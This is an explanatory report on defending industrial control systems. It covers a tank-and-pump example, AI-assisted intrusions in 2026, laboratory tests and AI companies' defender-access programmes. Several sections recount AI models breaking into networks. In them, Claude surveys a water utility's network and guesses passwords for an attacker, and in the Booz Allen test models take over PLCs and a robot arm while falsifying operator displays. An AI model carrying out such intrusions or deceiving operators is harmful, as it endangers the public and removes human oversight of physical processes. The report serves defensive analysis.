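# Using advanced AI to defend industrial control systems: early access for defenders, anomaly detection and attack detection

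## How industrial control systems work

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers and software that runs a physical process, such as treating water, moving gas through a pipeline, supplying power or assembling cars. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which includes all computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers office work such as email, invoices and customer records.

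For decades, plants ran specialised hardware on isolated networks, with protocols (the formats machines use to exchange messages) specific to each manufacturer. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, cheap standard networking then replaced much of that equipment as companies sought remote access and a view of production from the office. *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, by Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, traces today's exposure to that choice, because companies connected their systems for efficiency and deferred the security costs.

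### A tank, a pump and a controller

In a simple example, a pump at a small water plant lifts treated water into a tank that supplies a town. The tank is 4 metres deep and has a floor area of 20 square metres. The pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses 20 on an ordinary afternoon.

A level sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. The PLC at this plant is programmed to start the pump when the depth falls to 2 metres and stop it when the depth reaches 3 metres. These two depths are called set points. At each set point, the PLC sends a signal to the pump's motor switch, which is an actuator, a device that acts on the process. The pump changes the depth, the sensor measures the new depth, and the cycle starts again. This cycle is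 called a control loop, and here it runs without human involvement. Loops in real plants repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

The change in the water's depth equals the inflow minus the outflow, multiplied by the time and divided by the tank's floor area. With the pump on, the tank gains 40 cubic metres an hour, so the water rises 2 metres an hour. With the pump off, it falls 1 metre an hour. On a normal afternoon the depth therefore follows a sawtooth pattern, rising for half an hour and then falling for an hour, and anyone who knows the two flows can work out by hand what the sensor should show.

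Control-room staff watch all this on an operator screen, which shows the depth, the state of the pump and any alarms. They can also use the screen to change a set point or run the pump by hand. A data store called a historian keeps the readings with their times. An engineer's workstation holds the software for rewriting the PLC's program. In systems that cover many sites, a control centre may collect readings only every few seconds or once a minute, so the readings on the screen are always slightly out of date.

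The control room staff monitor the water only through readings that pass from the sensor to the PLC to the screen. At each step, a fault can make a reading wrong, or someone can change it.

Engineers sort this equipment into levels using a scheme called the Purdue Model. The version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, operator screens at level 2, historians at level 3, and the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5.

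The tank also has a float switch outside the control loop. It hangs near the rim, at 3.7 metres, and has its own wire to the pump's power supply. If the water lifts the float, the pump stops, whatever the PLC commands. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have a far more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from control systems so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some modern products let the two communicate, and some combine them in a single device.

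### How a plant differs from an office

Restarting an industrial control system is usually more disruptive than restarting an office computer. Many plants run continuously, and NIST notes that their owners often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, which is one reason security fixes arrive slowly. A restart can also do physical harm. At NASA, a security patch rebooted the computer controlling a large engineering oven. The oven stopped running and a fire started. The reboot had also interfered with the alarm, so the fire went unnoticed for three and a half hours and destroyed spacecraft hardware. Even scanning a network can be risky. In another incident, a routine scan to identify the devices on a live control network caused a nine-foot robot arm to swing through 180 degrees.

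The equipment is also old. NIST puts the life of a typical IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes lifecycles lasting decades. A PLC from 2005 may still be running a pump, with too little memory and processing power for security software.

Many industrial protocols do not authenticate commands, meaning they do not check who sent them. The age of these networks helps explain why. If a computer can reach the PLC over such a protocol and sends a correctly formed instruction to start the pump, the pump starts. CISA writes, "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption."

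Versions of the main protocols that perform this check have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed plant owners in five sectors to find out why so few use them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protective messages on electricity networks must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and owners feared that older devices could not do the extra computation in time. They also worried that a digital certificate might expire unnoticed and cause the system to discard a critical safety message. These fears are reasonable because losing a message in these systems can do more harm than having one overheard, so unauthenticated commands will probably remain in use for a long time.

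A control network does much the same thing every day, and CISA considers this regularity an advantage for defenders trying to spot unusual activity.

### The two stages of an attack

Getting into a plant's network and deliberately manipulating its process are separate tasks that require different skills. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) bases its model of industrial attacks on this distinction. A "kill chain" is the ordered list of steps an attacker has to complete, and defenders can stop the attack at any step.

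In stage one, the attacker breaks in. They research the company, gain a foothold through a route such as a malicious email or a stolen remote login, set up a way to keep communicating with the compromised machines, and copy information about the plant. This is much the same work as espionage, and attackers often go no further. A campaign using malware called Havex collected data on industrial systems from thousands of sites over at least three years, and when Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had documented any attempt to disrupt a process with it.

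In stage two the attacker builds something to affect one particular process, tests it on similar equipment, delivers it and sets it off. Stopping the pump at the water plant would take little knowledge, but overflowing the tank without anyone noticing would require the attacker to know about and deal with the set points, the float switch and the operator screen. Assante and Lee write that disrupting a control system is much easier than manipulating a process to produce a chosen effect. They also observe that attackers usually do the development work on their own premises, possibly long after the break-in. Defenders therefore rarely see this work, though they can see stage one and, perhaps much later, the attack itself.

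An attacker has almost nothing to do in stage one if the plant's owner has connected a PLC directly to the internet. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) is a joint warning from five US agencies about intruders who search for controllers connected this way.

Four cases from before the current generation of AI show how differently the second stage can turn out.

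- **Stuxnet**, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's network had no outside connection. It manipulated the controllers until centrifuges destroyed themselves, after what investigators believe were years of data-gathering.
- **Ukraine, December 2015.** Attackers remotely operated the breakers at more than 50 regional substations and cut power to over 225,000 customers, in the first known cyber attack on a power grid.
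- **Ukraine, December 2016.** Industroyer, the first known malware built specifically to attack a grid, blacked out the customers of one substation outside Kyiv for about an hour.
- **Triton**, in 2017, went after the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The system's redundant processors detected that their code no longer matched, and shut the process down safely.

Specialised tools did not guarantee a larger effect. The purpose-built malware used in 2016 caused a smaller blackout than remote switching had in 2015, and the Triton attack ended in a safe shutdown, which the safety system was designed to perform.

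### One high reading, several explanations

If the screen at the water plant shows a depth of 3.4 metres, operators need to find out why, because the PLC should have stopped the pump at 3 metres.

A *fault* is a failure that nobody intended, such as a worn sensor, a jammed switch or a bad software update. An *anomaly* is any departure in the data from the plant's normal behaviour, whatever the cause. An *intrusion*, in Assante and Lee's definition, is any attempt, successful or not, to gain access to the network or a system on it. An *attack* is a deliberate act that disrupts or alters the process, or falsifies what the staff can see of it. These categories overlap. An attack may show up as an anomaly, but an intruder who only copies files can leave every reading in the plant looking normal.

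The 3.4 on the screen is an anomaly whatever its cause. To find the cause, the staff need evidence other than the reading, starting with a measurement that someone takes by climbing the tank with a measuring tape.

| What happened | Depth by tape | Pump | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: the sensor jumps | 2.8 m | Off | The historian shows a rise of 0.6 m between two readings; the pump needs at least 12 minutes to deliver that much water |
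| Fault: the pump's switch jams | 3.4 m | On | The PLC's stop signal went out at 3 m, and the motor kept drawing current |
| Nothing wrong: staff fill the tank early, before maintenance | 3.4 m | On, by hand | A work order, and a colleague who remembers |
| Intrusion: a stranger's scan of the network garbles the reading | 2.8 m | Off | An unfamiliar computer contacted one device after another |
| Attack: someone raises the upper set point | 3.4 m | On | The set point in the PLC differs from the engineers' copy, and nobody ordered a change |
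| Attack: someone feeds the PLC a false reading | 1.9 m and falling | Off | The reading does not follow the flows in and out |

The table includes the scan because intruders sometimes cause damage by accident. Assante and Lee warn that just searching a control network for devices can disrupt communications or make equipment fail, before the intruder has planned any attack.

The tape shows whether the water is really high, but not why, because three of the six cases give the same 3.4 metres. To tell those cases apart, the staff need records of what people and computers did. NSA tells plants to look for signs of compromise such as connections from machines that engineers do not use, commands that change a PLC's memory outside the agreed maintenance periods, and configuration changes with no matching work order. None of these is proof, since an engineer in a hurry also changes set points without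 paperwork. OT devices often keep minimal logs, and where the protocol has no authentication, the record of a command may include a network address but cannot establish who sent it.

Incidents in industrial control systems can have misleading symptoms, whether the cause is a software update or a deliberate attack. In 2008, the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia went into a 48-hour emergency shutdown after a software update was installed on a single computer. Restarting the computer reset data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs, although the water level had not fallen. In 2000, a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, reportedly used a radio transmitter on as many as 46 occasions over two months to interfere with sewage pumping stations, and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. Pumping stations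 also break down on their own, so each malfunction, taken alone, could have looked like an ordinary fault.

If the water at the plant really is at 3.4 metres and rising, it will reach the float switch in nine minutes, so the staff have little time to respond. Stopping the pump is the obvious response, and in most of these cases it does no harm. In the last row it is the wrong response, because the tank is draining, the pump should be running, and the town will be out of water in about two hours. Assante and Lee describe attackers falsifying the plant's state so that the staff believe everything is normal. An attacker who could do that here would display a normal level of 2.6 metres, and the staff would have no reason to check. The most valuable evidence therefore comes from whatever the attacker cannot reach over the network, such as the tape, the float switch or a separate electricity meter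 on the pump.

### Two uses of AI

Defenders can use AI in two ways. One is to find and fix the weaknesses that let intruders in, using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before attackers have an equal one. Differential access means shaping who can use a model's cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. An example is Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology and security firms that the AI company Anthropic formed after its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Steffenson grants that the project may give defenders more time, but would rather see engineers make it impossible for any computer to cause the worst failures, as the float switch does for the tank.

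The other use of AI is to detect attacks by monitoring a plant's measurements and network traffic. CISA identifies applications for this at several levels of the Purdue Model. Some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models that look for anomalies locally. At the business levels, AI can analyse plant and office data together to look for threats, so it can consider an unusual tank reading alongside an unusual login.

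## What AI has changed for attackers on industrial systems

In the intrusions documented during 2026, attackers used AI to find industrial equipment and prepare attacks on it. In laboratory tests, AI models have gone further, taking control of PLCs and moving machinery. The laboratory results are the better guide to what attackers may soon be able to do, but each test removed some of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

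### Attacks in the field

According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the first known case of an attacker using commercial AI to identify and target an OT environment took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which sells industrial security products, to help with the utility's part of the case. For Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, analysts examined more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

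The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce structured notes in Spanish. In January 2026, after the attacker had broken into the utility's office network, Claude surveyed it and found a server that connected the office with the plant's equipment. Although nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, it identified the server as a possible route to the plant and rated it a valuable target. Claude then made many automated attempts to guess the server's password, all of which failed. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

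The intrusion therefore never left stage one of the kill chain. The case was new because the attacker had previously shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Within hours of getting into the office network, Claude identified the target and explained why it mattered. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and kept improving it during the intrusion. Dragos estimates that building such tools used to take days or weeks and here took hours. The techniques were already public, and Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. In May 2026 it also said that it had not seen AI carry out attacks on industrial systems autonomously, despite public alarm about the idea.

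A campaign against US water utilities disrupted services in the summer of 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that by early August dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions aimed at their PLCs. The attackers changed passwords and left staff temporarily unable to monitor their systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some utilities briefly suspended water service, and others had sewage floods.

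It is uncertain who was responsible. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes Iran-linked groups as the suspects, and Greig is equally cautious. Federal agencies had warned in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, which makes the suspicion plausible but does not prove it. Neither Greig nor Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers used AI against the water utilities.

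On 19 August, NSA and four other US agencies issued warning AA26-231A about Siemens controllers. It describes intruders who use AI to write attack scripts from public information about the controllers and their known flaws. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring software and can read and change a PLC's memory. The targets include five series of Siemens PLCs, some versions of which run safety functions. The sectors the intruders have targeted most are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

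The agencies call this an active threat, but the activity they describe is reconnaissance and preparation. They think the intruders are probably studying particular plants and refining their techniques against particular PLC models to cause disruption later. Some of the intruders have already written to PLC memory, possibly as a test. The agencies report no physical damage, name no culprit, and do not say how many victims there are or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. To Greig, the water campaign appears to have spread to other sectors, but the agencies do not make that connection. The advisory is good evidence that attackers are using AI to prepare, but it does not show how much AI contributed to the disruption at water utilities.

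### Tests in the laboratory

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, contains a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the attack. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT), because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and no model had succeeded when Digital Watch published *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* around the start of May 2026.

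That changed within weeks, when Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 in a later round of testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the three successes on Cooling Tower are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The tests also leave out the initial break-in, since they start with the attacker already inside the network.

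Three successes in ten probably underestimates what the best models could now do on Cooling Tower. The score depends on how much computing the testers allow. In its earlier runs, AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving when the budget ran out. Newer models are also better at the IT work that initially held Mythos Preview back. In Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, which ranks models by their attack skills, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of a test network in every attempt.

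Forescout, a security company, tested Claude on a physical controller rather than in a simulated range and published the results on 1 September 2026. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of PLC made by WAGO, using a flaw they had discovered in earlier work. They wanted to know whether Claude could adapt the attack to a similar PLC, so they gave it the attack, a copy of the second PLC's internal software, analysis tools and access to the device itself.

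Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the PLC but could not take control of it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was, helped it interpret the software and steered it away from false leads. With that help, it ran its own code on the PLC without a password. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of model time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. After solving the central problem, Claude produced two working variations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to turn the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the device.

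Forescout admits that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the PLC. Destroying it would also have exposed an attacker who wanted to stay hidden in a plant, because staff notice when a controller fails. But the test did not use the strongest models of its time, which Forescout identifies as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Attacks of this type can also have serious effects. In earlier research without this AI assistance, Forescout used the original attack in a scenario that overrode the safety system of a movable bridge, although that took a lot of expertise.

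The most ambitious of these tests came from the consulting firm Booz Allen in October 2026. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated testbed in Virginia with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. The testers gave the frontier models the ranges of network addresses to work in, but no engineering documents, source code or advice about OT.

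The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, a figure also given in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. Another model took over the control-room display after its first attempt failed. It also found that a single server gave it access to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, and that it could send those devices commands while falsifying what the staff saw.

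That last finding is the most worrying, because an attacker who wanted to overflow the tank at the small water plant unnoticed would need control of both the PLC and the screen. Even then, the float switch would stop the pump. Such an opportunity is also harder to use well than to identify, because a real attacker would have to know which false readings the staff would believe and what the process would do next.

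The test was also artificial in that the models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened, and they mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols. Firewalls and other protections slowed them down. One PLC rejected a stop command at first, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way, so an unprotected network doesn't fully explain the result.

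### How much of this needed AI?

This evidence may mean that AI is removing a shortage of expertise that used to protect industrial plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attackers who reach machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In an attack on a food plant, for example, the intruder locked staff out by changing the central controller's credentials, which took no knowledge of how the machinery worked. If ignorance has been holding such attackers back, a model that can explain the machinery could make them much more dangerous.

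Security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) largely agree. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos argues that attackers can now learn from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security points out that some industrial systems exist in only a dozen copies worldwide. Developing an attack on one of them used not to be worth an expert's time, but he thinks it becomes worthwhile if the work costs "$3 and three minutes" with a language model.

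Forescout's experiment suggests that this price is too low for difficult work on a PLC. Its final stage cost about 180 times as much and took about 170 times as long, with an expert helping. Wieczorek may well be right about easier tasks, such as reading a manual or working out which flaw a manufacturer's update has fixed, and about where prices are heading.

The Mexican case is stronger evidence for this reading because the attacker really was a novice in industrial systems. It also contradicts a forecast from around 2020. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would make skilled attackers better without helping unskilled ones. That forecast concerned models trained on a plant's data and did not account for general-purpose chatbots, which can explain unfamiliar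 equipment and write software on request. These chatbots seem to help beginners a good deal.

The other reading is that attackers are succeeding because plants leave devices exposed to the internet and protect them with weak passwords. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the security company Finite State, told Alspach that most attacks on OT have not required anything particularly novel. He expects AI to increase the number and pace of ordinary attacks. Forescout likewise says the disruption at US water utilities shows that attackers do not need sophisticated methods when a PLC is exposed.

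Default passwords helped the models get through Booz Allen's testbed, while in Monterrey password guesses failed and the attacker gave up on the plant. The models and networks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that basic precautions still stop some AI-assisted attacks. They will not stop all of them, because Forescout's attack needed no password and Booz Allen's models got past several protections that were working as intended.

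The two readings are compatible, because exposed devices and weak passwords explain how attackers get in, and AI lets more people exploit them, and faster. NSA and its partners make both points in the same advisory, writing that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for attacks on industrial systems and that the PLCs at high risk are those exposed to the internet. Some owners do not know that their PLCs are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection.

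It is much less certain how much AI helps with the second stage of an attack. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance in the advisory is the first half of an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". This is believable if the attacker only wants to stop a pump or lock staff out of a controller, as the water campaign showed. But it conflicts with Assante and Lee's view that manipulating a process to get a chosen effect is the hard part. Booz Allen's test weakens their view somewhat, since the models worked out a good deal about an unfamiliar plant on their own, but moving a robot arm is still far from controlling a chemical process. Most of the people making these assessments also sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, so the more restrained conclusions from Dragos and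 Forescout are easier to trust.

Attackers' speed is a problem for defenders even if AI never becomes good at the second stage. Control-room staff who take half an hour to investigate an unfamiliar login would be too late to stop an attack like the 16-minute run. Defenders can also use AI to save time. Researchers at PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, used it to cut the work of defending a simulated water plant against a complex attack from weeks to three hours.

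AI mainly changes who might attack a small water utility. In the past, few people would have taken the trouble to learn how its pump and tank worked, and an attacker who found its network by chance might not have recognised the PLC. Now that attackers can use AI, the utility can no longer count on that lack of effort or knowledge. It should first disconnect the PLC from the internet, replace the default password and keep the float switch on its own wire. These precautions are still cheap and do not require a frontier model.

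## What differential access means and who offers it

A frontier model that can find flaws in a PLC's software is useful to both the PLC's manufacturer and would-be attackers. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), presents differential access as a strategy for shifting the cybersecurity balance towards defence by controlling who gets such capabilities.

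IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* offers AI developers three approaches, each for a different level of risk. For lower-risk capabilities, developers *promote access* by opening them to everyone and encouraging important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, they *manage access* by controlling distribution and giving certain defenders priority. For the highest-risk capabilities, which the report equates with those of a nation-state, they *deny by default* and give access only to a few selected defenders.

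IAPS treats these as points on a continuum, and defenders get some access at every point. A developer that locked a dangerous model away from everyone would therefore not be practising differential access, and neither would one that released a model to the public without helping defenders use it.

IAPS tells developers to choose defenders by considering how securely an organisation could use the capability and how much society or the wider security system depends on that organisation. These criteria can conflict. For example, a town depends completely on its small water utility, but the utility may have nobody who could keep the login to a powerful model safe.

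### Four forms of access

Announcements of these programmes often combine four different offers.

*Early access* means that defenders can use a capability before others can. This gives them a head start until attackers get an equal capability from any source.

*Tiered access* can continue after a model's public release. AI companies put automatic filters on their public models that block much cybersecurity work, because a request to analyse malware looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal. Vetted users get looser filters, and those who pass stricter vetting may get even looser ones.

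*Subsidised access* only changes the price. A utility with free credit for a public model has no head start over an attacker who pays for the same model.

The fourth offer is help with using a model, such as training or visits from engineers. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, concedes in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that access is "only useful if frontline defenders have the training and support" to use it well.

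### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 as an early-access programme close to IAPS's deny-by-default approach. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and did not plan to release the model generally. The eleven included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but no utility or PLC manufacturer.

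Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. AISI gave each early attempt on its simulated plant a budget of 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at those rates, depending on the mix of input and output.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 original partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power and water among the industries poorly represented in the first group. Every new partner had to meet security requirements before getting the model, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a small town's waterworks was unlikely to be chosen. Anthropic also expected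 many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027).

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked some high-risk cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic was now applying two of IAPS's approaches to much the same technology, by opening general abilities to everyone and reserving the riskier cyber abilities for vetted users.

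In August, Anthropic added an indirect route. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users instruct the model directly. Anthropic therefore began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert, so customers cannot ask the model to write an attack.

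On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had been giving vetted security teams looser filters on less powerful models (Reuters, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, 2026). The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws. Anthropic considers it the right tier for most operators of critical infrastructure, accepts both individuals and organisations, and aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks to test an organisation's own systems. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users in each. An infrastructure operator that applies must show its listing in a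 sector registry and evidence of its testing team's skills. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but demand has slowed reviews.

Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids, and each organisation can have up to 25 users. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into this tier.

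All three tiers forbid causing physical damage. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up their passwords).

Two other programmes are aimed more directly at public services. In June Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. The full $15 million would fund 150 awards of that size. Anthropic may also offer places to special districts that support power, water and ports. Participants get weekly training and support, but they use publicly available models, so the programme doesn't give them early access. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term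 commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states.

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, is Anthropic's only programme designed specifically for operational technology. Its members are companies that already protect or equip plants, and Anthropic (2026) promises them frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research. The eleven founding partners are four consultancies (Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen), five security companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Nozomi Networks, Dragos and Insane Cyber) and two equipment makers (Hitachi and the PLC manufacturer Rockwell Automation). Dragos and Booz Allen also produced some of the main evidence about what AI can do for attackers of industrial systems, so they now have a business relationship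 with one of the companies whose models they assess.

Partners are to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. Hitachi will also contribute its knowledge of operational technology to working groups (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). At launch, Anthropic did not say whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*).

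### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI now describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red as the tiers. An earlier version had three levels, from GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for approved specialists.

The current tiers date from August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier to most defenders. Blue gives them general-purpose models, which at launch included GPT-5.6 Sol, for finding flaws, reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking that patches work. The Red tier adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced research and confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

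Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI itself says only that it has adapted the safeguards to authorised defensive work, so Blue users should probably still expect some refusals. OpenAI introduced the tiers days after delaying a newer model, Astra, for reaching critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

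By early September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. On 3 September it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment to defenders with few resources. The programme gives priority to water and wastewater utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI is starting in the United States and wants recipients to use the money by early March 2027.

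Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, not cash. A utility could use it to have a model review old code, but not to buy a replacement PLC. The offer also includes training and technical support. OpenAI's earlier offer to states and utilities, made after the summer's attacks on water systems, was for up to $1 million in help.

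Part of the training will come through a trial with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings with thousands of US public bodies and helps them with incidents. The trial will teach an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders to check findings, decide which matter most and organise repairs. OpenAI has not said how large the group is.

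A week after the $1 billion announcement, OpenAI reached an agreement with the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. Under the agreement, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body, from federal agencies to tribal governments, is approved for Daybreak Blue and pays half the commercial price. These bodies can also apply for Red at full price. The agreement lasts until the end of 2028. A town that runs its own waterworks would presumably qualify, while a privately owned utility would have to apply in the ordinary way.

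### The US government and the August letter

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, the day Glasswing expanded. In it, he asked for early access for the government itself. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes a voluntary process in which developers would give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Selected companies would then get access before the public.

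The process applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The order also tells federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks, which are unlikely to get early access, obtain cybersecurity tools. PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development* notes that these tools may include covered frontier models where appropriate.

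The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury Secretary leads it, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Its job is to coordinate organisations' searches for flaws, confirm what they find, and decide which flaws to repair first. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gold Eagle uses frontier models such as Mythos and sends the results to defenders in government and industry. A utility can therefore benefit from it without using a model itself.

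At the end of August, the federal government also started a six-month trial of cybersecurity and AI tools at water systems in Texas. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that the results will inform a possible expansion to utilities across the country.

On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations from cybersecurity, technology, critical infrastructure, finance and AI published an open letter calling for urgent collective action across industry and government. They wanted to act during what OpenAI calls the "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use AI to close security gaps before attackers exploit them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the same appeal in an essay called *The Defender's Window*. The $1 billion commitment followed a week after the letter.

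In December 2026 the main programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Who can join | What they get | Price or credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | Tiered access for defensive work | Paid account |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house testing teams | Tiered access for authorised test attacks | Paid business account |
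| Anthropic: Specialized Access, including Glasswing members | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | The fewest restrictions | Paid business account; Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits |
| Anthropic: state and local programme | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Public models, training and support | Up to $15 million in credits overall |
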